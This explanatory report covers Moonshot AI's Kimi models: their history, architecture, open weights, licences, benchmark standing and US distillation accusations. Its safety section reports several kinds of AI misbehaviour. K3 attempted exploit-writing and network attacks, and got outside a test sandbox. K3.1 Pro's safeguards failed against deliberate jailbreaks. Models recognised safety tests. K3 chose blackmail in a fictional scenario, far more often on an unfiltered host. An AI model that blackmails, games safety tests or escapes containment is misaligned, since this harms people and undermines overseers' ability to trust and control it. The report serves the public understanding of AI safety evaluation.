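# Moonshot AI and the Kimi Models: Capabilities, Open Weights and Safety

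## What is Moonshot AI, and what has it built?

Moonshot AI is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing with about 300 employees. It makes the Kimi chatbot and a series of large language models of the same name. Since July 2025 it has published the weights of its main models, the numbers learned in training, so that others can run and modify the models on their own machines. The largest, Kimi K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro, each have 2.8 trillion of these numbers, also called parameters, more than any open-weight model before them.

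Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. They had been classmates at Tsinghua University and played in a rock band together. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, which turned fifty the month the company was founded. Kimi, the name of its models, is Yang's English nickname.

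Yang, the chief executive, came from research and co-wrote two well-known papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Models at the time processed text in fixed-length segments and carried nothing over from one to the next. Transformer-XL stored the network's intermediate results for each segment and fed them into the next, so the model could pick up connections across a much longer stretch of text. XLNet trained a model to predict the words of a passage in many different orders, not just from left to right, so that it learned to use the context on both sides of a word.

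His stated aim for Moonshot is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. He has set three milestones on the way: long context, a multimodal world model (one that learns how the world behaves from images and video as well as text), and a general architecture that keeps improving itself without human input. The products have roughly followed that order, with long context in 2023 and images and video later. The self-improving architecture remains an ambition, though a model has already helped Moonshot's engineers with a small part of the work. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, late in K3's own development.

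Moonshot's valuation has risen from $300 million to $50 billion, and nearly all of that increase came after the company started giving away its model weights. It had 40 employees when it raised its first $60 million at the $300 million valuation. In February 2024 the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba led a $1 billion round that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion, and Alibaba ended up with a stake of about 36%. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested that August at a valuation of $3.3 billion. The valuation then changed little for more than a year. DoNews' *Kimi*, a running feed of Chinese headlines about the company, puts it at $4.3 billion in December 2025, $10–12 billion in February 2026 and above $20 billion in May. Moonshot opened its next round at $30 billion, excluding the new investment, as TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half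 a year* (2026) reported in June. It closed a round at $35 billion on 30 July, two weeks after launching K3. By October the valuation was $50 billion and the company was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

### The long-context chatbot

A language model can use only the text that fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens, or pieces of words. The first Kimi, in October 2023, could handle 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation, about the length of a novel. A user could load a whole annual report, or a contract with all its annexes, and ask questions about it. With a small window, the user had to split the document, and the model would probably get a question wrong if the answer depended on both page 3 and page 300. The long window was an easy advantage to explain to customers, and Yang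 had worked on the problem of limited context in Transformer-XL.

In March 2024 Moonshot announced a version of Kimi that could take 2 million characters of input. So many people tried it that the service went down for two days from 21 March, and the company apologised. Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory, because a standard model compares each new token with every earlier one and has to keep intermediate results for all of them. Moonshot built Mooncake, the platform that runs Kimi, around storing and reusing those results. Mooncake processes 100 billion tokens a day, and the paper describing it won a best paper award at FAST, a leading conference on data storage.

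Kimi's lead with consumers did not last. It fell from third in monthly active users on one tracker in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, and from then on its reputation outside China came from models that people could download.

### From K1.5 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K1.5 in January 2025, before that turn. It published a report on the model's training but did not release the weights. K1.5 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. Moonshot trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which follows the first pass over general text and shapes how a model behaves and performs tasks. Moonshot said K1.5 matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model.

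K2 followed in July 2025 with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot designed it to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that ordinary text contains few examples of such work, so the team created its own. It generated large numbers of tools and tasks, had agents attempt the tasks in simulated and real environments, and trained K2 on the attempts that the team could verify as correct. The team then used reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable answers and partly on open-ended tasks where K2 graded its own output against a written rubric.

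K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, combined the two lines of work. It reasons between steps and can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human intervention. For example, it can search, read the results, run a calculation, notice a gap and search again. K2.5 added image and video input in January 2026. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) argues for training on text and images together, rather than adding vision to a language model late in training, as was usual. K2.5 also introduced "Agent Swarm", in which the model splits a job among up to 100 copies of itself working in parallel. Moonshot released K2.6 in April, marketing it mainly for long coding jobs, and followed it with a coding model, K2.7 Code, in June.

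Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and conceded that it still trailed the two strongest US models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and no company could serve it cheaply if it used all of them for every token (a word or part of a word). It therefore uses a mixture-of-experts design, as K2 did. Nearly every layer of K3 contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects the best 16, and the layer combines their outputs without using the other 880. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry; training determines which tokens go to which expert.

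Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. That is nearly 4% of the total, although only 16 of the 896 experts, less than 2%, are selected for each token. The share of parameters is higher because some parts of the network run for every token, including two shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to the rest of the text. The computation needed for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the model's capacity to store knowledge grows with the total. In the Kimi Team's small experiments for K2, which held the active parameters constant, a model with 48 experts for each one in use needed 1.69 times less computation than a model with 8 for each one in use to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. K2 uses the ratio of 48, and K3 raises it to 56.

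With K3, Moonshot also returned to the problem of long text. In 69 of the model's 93 layers, it replaced standard attention with its own Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a record of every token. This makes a context window of about 1 million tokens practical. That is slightly less text than the 2 million characters Moonshot advertised in 2024, assuming the first Kimi's ratio of characters to tokens, but nobody outside the company could get the 2024 model's weights.

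K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the same size as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Moonshot also removed hacking-related material from the model's training before release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by 5 November.

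### What releasing the weights permits

Anyone with enough computing power can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, the blog Interconnected wrote on the day the weights came out. The router may select any expert at any moment, so the whole model has to be readily accessible, and the files total 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Few individuals have the equipment, although *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, mentions developers who ran K3 on clusters of consumer cards. Most people who want to use K3 without going through Moonshot will rent it from a hosting company. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on one marketplace on the first day.

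The change of host matters a good deal for safety. Developers use two kinds of safeguards to stop a model from helping with harm. In post-training, they teach the model to refuse certain requests, and whoever hosts it can also run filters that check what goes in and what comes out. Moonshot's filters stay on Moonshot's servers, so another host may run different filters or none. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 both through Moonshot's service with the filter on and through an outside host that ran the official weights without such a filter.

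A downloaded copy of a Kimi model includes its trained refusals, but anyone who has the copy can retrain it. Most retraining is for ordinary business purposes. The US coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on K2.5, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with the hosting company Fireworks AI to adapt K3 for legal work under the name Tenet. Retraining can also weaken or remove refusals, intentionally or not. With K2, a person doesn't need to retrain the model to avoid them, because Moonshot also published the base model, the version from before post-training shaped its behavior.

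Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Even if Moonshot deleted its own files, every existing copy would still work. Moonshot can't repair those copies either. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can fix a dangerous flaw for all its users at once, or cut off a customer who abuses the model. Businesses that build on Kimi like this permanence because nobody can take the model away from them, which is also why it worries people who work on safety.

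Open weights also fall short of full open source, which would let outsiders examine how a model was made. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, notes that the model card does not disclose the specific datasets used to pre-train K3. Outsiders can therefore study what the model does but cannot check what it was trained on, including whether Moonshot left out dangerous material.

### The licences

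Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence, a short licence common in software that lets people do almost anything with the work, but added one condition. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K2" in that product.

K3's licence keeps that display rule under the new name and adds a rule for businesses that sell access to language models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Reported terms give Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue, though the licence doesn't specify a rate. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it. Companies that use K3 internally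 don't need this agreement. Neither do companies that build K3 into a feature of their own product, though the display rule still applies if the product is large enough.

The conditions protect Moonshot's income and name, but neither licence has a clause against harmful use. K2's one added condition is about displaying the name. K3's licence says only that use must comply with applicable laws and regulations, which bind people anyway and vary by country. A ban on uses such as weapons work or hacking would have given Moonshot grounds to act against a hosting company that allowed such customers, though it would not have stopped a criminal with a private copy. The public licence does not require hosts to run filters, though Moonshot's separate agreements with large hosts are an obvious place to require them.

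## How close do the Kimi models come to the leading US models?

The best Kimi models have been close behind the best US models since late 2025, and have matched them on some tests. The size of the gap depends on the task and who runs the test. In October 2026, K3.1 Pro came fourth on a widely used independent ranking, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. US officials and the US company Anthropic say that Moonshot narrowed the gap partly by training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models.

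### K2 Thinking: one test, two scores

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out. CAISI found that the model solved 56.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, while Moonshot had reported 71.3%. The benchmark is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem by editing the project's code so that it passes the project's tests.

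Most of K2 Thinking's 15.1-point drop probably came from the change in test conditions rather than from exaggeration, because GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, dropped as well. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, notes that OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5. CAISI measured 63.0%, which is 11.9 points lower. The remaining difference of about three points between the two models' drops is too small to support a firm conclusion, since chance alone can move a score on 500 tasks by about two points in either direction.

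Test conditions matter this much because a language model can't open a file or run a program by itself. Testers put it inside software, usually called a harness, that gives it tools, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. If the harness stops after 50 steps, a model that would have fixed a bug at step 60 fails. A model can also make mistakes with an editing tool that expects changes in an unfamiliar format. A company can choose the harness and limits that suit its own model, and may have trained the model with the same tools. An outside tester comparing models from several companies has no reason to favour any of them.

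The fairest comparison therefore uses scores from the same tester. In CAISI's tests, K2 Thinking scored 6.8 points below GPT-5, while the companies' own figures imply a gap of 3.6 points. K2 Thinking also scored 10.5 points below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released almost six months earlier.

CAISI found a far wider gap in hacking. Cybench is a set of security challenges in which the model must break into a program or system to find hidden text. K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of them and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Even gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, did better than K2 Thinking, with 49.5%. The gap was small on exam-style questions. K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5 scored 86.9%. On SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, K2 Thinking was slightly ahead, with 93.1% against 91.8%.

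Scores that high leave little room for a better model to pull away, but scores were much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 22.3% for K2 Thinking and 26.5% for GPT-5 when neither could use tools, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking led by 44.9% to 41.7% when the models could use tools. Both results may be right, because Moonshot had trained K2 Thinking to search and calculate in the middle of its reasoning, and it published results for the version of the test where this training helps.

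### K3 and K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. At the end of April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). When Moonshot launched K3 in July, it placed the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of every other model it had tested, including GPT-5.5. By Moonshot's own account, then, K3 was about three months behind the US lead.

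The independent Intelligence Index ranked K3 similarly, placing it third overall and first among open models with a score of 57, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 was no longer especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about half that of Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government tests found K3 much further behind in carrying out cyberattacks.

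*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall on the Artificial Analysis index in October, with a score of 55, up from 44 for K3. K3 had scored 57 in July. Its score probably fell because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder set of tests, so index scores from different months can't be compared directly.

Most of the improvement was in work that takes many steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model does realistic jobs through a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 13% for K3 and 67% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, so here the company's figure was the lower one. The other results that Franzen gives from Artificial Analysis show where K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models that autumn, and where it hadn't:

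| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software tasks) | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 23% | 25% | 32% |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the standard formula, K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead over K3 means it should win about 86% of their comparisons, and its 20-point deficit to Opus 5.5 means it should win about 47% of those.

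This pattern fits how Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training. Practice on many tasks teaches a model to use tools, check its work and carry on after a failure, but it seems to do less for the knowledge and reasoning that hard physics problems demand. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro trailed by even more on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing. It scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. K2 Thinking had lagged most on long practical tasks. A year later, Moonshot had largely closed that gap in coding and office work, and K3.1 Pro lagged most on difficult science.

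The fourth place dates from 24 October 2026. US companies have released stronger models since, so K3.1 Pro has probably slipped.

### Distillation and Anthropic's accusations

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers and, if the training data includes the teacher's reasoning, can also learn how to reach them. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute with Moonshot is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a lab in Beijing can't simply open an account.

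Anthropic first publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, which together produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 3.4 million of these exchanges, made through hundreds of accounts, to Moonshot. Moonshot's requests focused on reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images. Anthropic said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. Anthropic traced the campaign by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

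The second, more serious accusation came on 10 September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude's Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July 2026, and more than 151 million by Alibaba, but did not say how many of Moonshot's were used as training data.

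Anthropic also described how Moonshot obtained Claude's reasoning, which customers do not normally see in full. With each answer, Anthropic sends a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, called a thinking signature, so that Claude can use that reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic said that Moonshot saved these signatures, started new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text.

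The relayed requests contained material that Kimi's users are unlikely to have wanted an American company to see. One user, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords or keys from several Chinese firms.

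These claims are specific, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing them. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't inspect the evidence, which is in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also advocates export controls on chips, and in its February post it used the distillation campaigns as an argument for those controls.

If the account of the relaying is right, it also casts some doubt on the test results. Until Moonshot released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, outsiders could test the models only through Moonshot's own service, where they could not tell which model had answered. Anthropic has not alleged that Moonshot relayed any benchmark questions. Still, the most reliable scores are those that testers can repeat on the downloaded weights.

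### The US government's allegations

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of large-scale distillation of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs, and that researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates left enough time for this. Pretraining takes far longer than Moonshot would have had, but it could have used Fable's outputs in post-training, the last stage of training. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios said that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to the "large-scale, covert" kind.

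On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further. In a joint advisory, they named six Chinese companies and said that distillation was the core of how they develop models. They said that Moonshot's campaign had begun by mid-2025, and that the company had used data from Fable 5 to train K3 and data from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to train K2, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

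The Fable claim is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's report, published two days later. Anthropic said one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, but it named only Opus when describing Moonshot's campaign. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out. The K2 claim also fits poorly with the dates. K2 came out in July 2025, so Moonshot must have collected any GPT-4o data for it at the very start of the campaign or earlier, unless the agencies meant one of the later K2 models.

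Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. On 31 July Bloomberg News reported that Alibaba's cloud business had given Moonshot access to 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and that Moonshot could use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through south-east Asia. Alibaba denied providing the H200s. Training a model the size of K3 takes many advanced chips. Knowing where Moonshot got them could show whether someone broke or got around US export rules, but it would not help much in judging whether Moonshot copied Claude.

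### Replies from China

Moonshot had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the US agencies' advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

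China's internet regulator opened an investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek over user data that may have reached Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. It had summoned all seven labs that Anthropic accused, then focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. No outcome is publicly known. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 22 September officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty, and that neither company had commented publicly.

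The investigation concerns Chinese users' data, not whether Moonshot wronged Anthropic. It could still test the accusation, because the regulator can question Moonshot's staff and Anthropic can't. If the regulator finds that Kimi users' requests went to Claude, that would confirm the relaying but not establish what Moonshot did with the replies.

### Moonshot's own research

If everything Anthropic says is true, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, misled its customers and trained on Claude's reasoning. It would still have had to design and train a model of K3's size, and Claude's answers to users' questions are little help with that.

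Moonshot has published much of its work on the problem, including work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The standard optimiser, AdamW, calculates the size of the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Other researchers invented Muon and showed that it worked on small models. In "Muon is Scalable for LLM Training", researchers from Moonshot and the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters and found that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW. For K2, Moonshot added a step that kept some of the model's internal values from growing too large, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden jumps in error that can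 ruin a long run.

K3 also has a new way of passing information between its layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total, and later layers receive only the total. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let the model select which earlier results to use. Moonshot AI says that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The company credits this to better training methods and data as well as the new design, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the architecture.

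The quantities also make it unlikely that distillation explains everything. The US agencies wrote that all six companies together took billions of tokens. Even 100 billion would be less than 1% of the text used to pre-train K2. But post-training uses much less text, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected.

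Post-training is also where K3.1 Pro made its gains, and they were largest in coding and tool use, the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot was after. This pattern fits the accusation and Moonshot's explanation equally well, so benchmark scores can't show which is right. It fits Moonshot's explanation because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, and coding has plenty of those.

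The next few Kimi models may better indicate how much Moonshot depends on distillation. Anthropic says it is closing the route through thinking signatures. If it and the other US companies stop Moonshot from distilling their models and Kimi still keeps pace, distillation was probably a shortcut that Moonshot could do without. If Kimi then falls behind on long coding jobs in particular, the US agencies' view that distillation is the core of its development will look much stronger.

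## What have outside tests found about the models' safety?

Outside testers have found that Kimi K3 can carry out a simple cyberattack by itself, though far less reliably than the strongest US models. Its safeguards do not stop it from trying. Tests of the models' behaviour, such as whether they recognise a safety test, have given less settled results that vary greatly with the conditions. Most of this evidence concerns K3 and earlier models. Moonshot says it has since reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

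### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures how well a model writes exploits, which are working methods of using a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

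For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test does not include finding the flaw. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the test checks for 16 signs of progress and reports the share that the model achieves across all the flaws. The easiest signs to achieve are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Harder ones include reading and changing memory that should be off limits, and taking control of what the program does next. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

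K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai and previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's 32% therefore reflects only partial progress, and an attacker gains very little from crashing a browser without being able to run code in it.

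K3 was closer to some US models that were already on sale. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24% in the K3 assessment, so the two reports' scores may not be exactly comparable, but the difference is small.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a 32-step attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times out of ten. K3's other nine attempts must have averaged about 15 steps, or roughly half the attack.

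Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, but the one success shows that K3 can succeed, and an attacker can try again. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run that long at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. At either price, ten attempts would cost less than $1,000.

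This network is easier to attack than a real company's because it has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers made sure that a route through it exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone tells it to and gives it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI also thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it does not tune the set-up to get the best performance from them. It planned to test K3 on its wider set of hacking tasks once the weights were released.

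The testers ran the US models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards. The scores are a fair guide to which model is more capable, but they probably exaggerate how much less useful K3 is to an attacker, who may get more out of a weaker model that carries out a request than a stronger one that blocks it.

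The security firm Irregular later tested a copy of K3 that it hosted itself, so there was no doubt about which model was answering. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three groups of tests:

- K3 did well on short technical tasks, and was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.
- It became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, where the model has to keep an attack going across several stages and systems. GLM-5.2 had solved none.
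- It solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which asks for open-ended research into flaws in real targets, though Irregular said it made meaningful progress.

Every publicly tested model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved challenges in early 2026, so K3 was only months behind them in solving any. Irregular describes K3's results without giving success rates, so we can't tell how often it would succeed. The firm thinks K3 mainly lacks reliability over a long attack, rather than knowledge of security. The government tests support that view, since K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts and got stuck in the other nine.

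Defenders can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models gain the same abilities. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 improved on GLM-5.2 about a month after that model came out, but the gap may not have narrowed further, because the best closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April 2026.

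In August 2026 the US firm Frontier Security said that K3 had got outside a test environment developed by the UK institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Ticong reported in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) that people disagreed about how far the environment's configuration was to blame.

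### Willingness to help

UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network. This would matter even if K3 were worse at hacking, and a model with poor safeguards becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest how a model can have safety training and still do such work. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, each with up to 300 turns, and it never refused. Security researchers also write exploits, often to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix, so an attacker's request can look just like theirs if it states no motive. K3 may have the same weakness, but the K3 assessment did not include a matching set of openly malicious requests.

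There is less evidence on biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which included Kimi K2.6 as a comparison model, found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. This implies that K2.6 answered them even more often than GLM-5.2. CAISI left the US companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models without added ones, as anyone with a downloaded copy could, so the results are closer than the hacking scores to what a user would actually encounter. But CAISI only measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show how much they would help someone who meant harm.

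Testers have also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that K2.6 resisted a three-year-old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though resisting one old and famous attack is a low bar. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with as many as 99.4% when the researchers deliberately attacked its safeguards. The low rate for direct requests is reassuring about casual misuse but has little bearing on what a determined attacker could do.

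### Evaluation awareness

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

In June 2026, Neo Research, an AI safety evaluation lab in Singapore, published a study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, in Chinese models. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts the model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored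 highest, at nearly 80%.

Published accounts differ on what the 60% measures. The announcement for a talk about the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, describes it as the share of test instances in which K2.6 exhibited evaluation awareness. The Next Web makes a much stronger claim, that K2.6 recognised the test and also adjusted its responses in a majority of cases. A model can note in its reasoning that a story looks invented and still behave as it otherwise would have. Neither account describes comparing the runs in which K2.6 recognised the test with similar runs in which it showed no sign of doing so, which would be needed to show that recognition changed its behaviour. The safer reading is that K2.6 showed signs of recognising the test in 60% of runs, and that nobody outside Neo Research can say how often this affected what it did.

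Even on that reading, the result is a reason to put less trust in any good score K2.6 gets on this kind of test. Chow quotes Clement Neo, the lab's founder, as worrying that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model behaves in use.

K2.6's high score doesn't mean it is more dangerous than V4 Pro, though. Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. V4 Pro sometimes noticed that the situation was fictional, but did not act on this consistently. Recognising an artificial situation is partly a sign of a capable model. The Anthropic test is also well known, so a model trained on recent text may have read about it. A new and more realistic test might give a lower figure for K2.6, and would be better evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

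### The effect of hosting and settings

K3's safety results also depend on who hosts the model and how they set it up. In August 2026, Agarwal, of Anzen Research, compared Moonshot's filtered service with an unfiltered outside host. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the outside host.

| Test | Moonshot's service, filter and reasoning on | Outside host, no filter, reasoning off |
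|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
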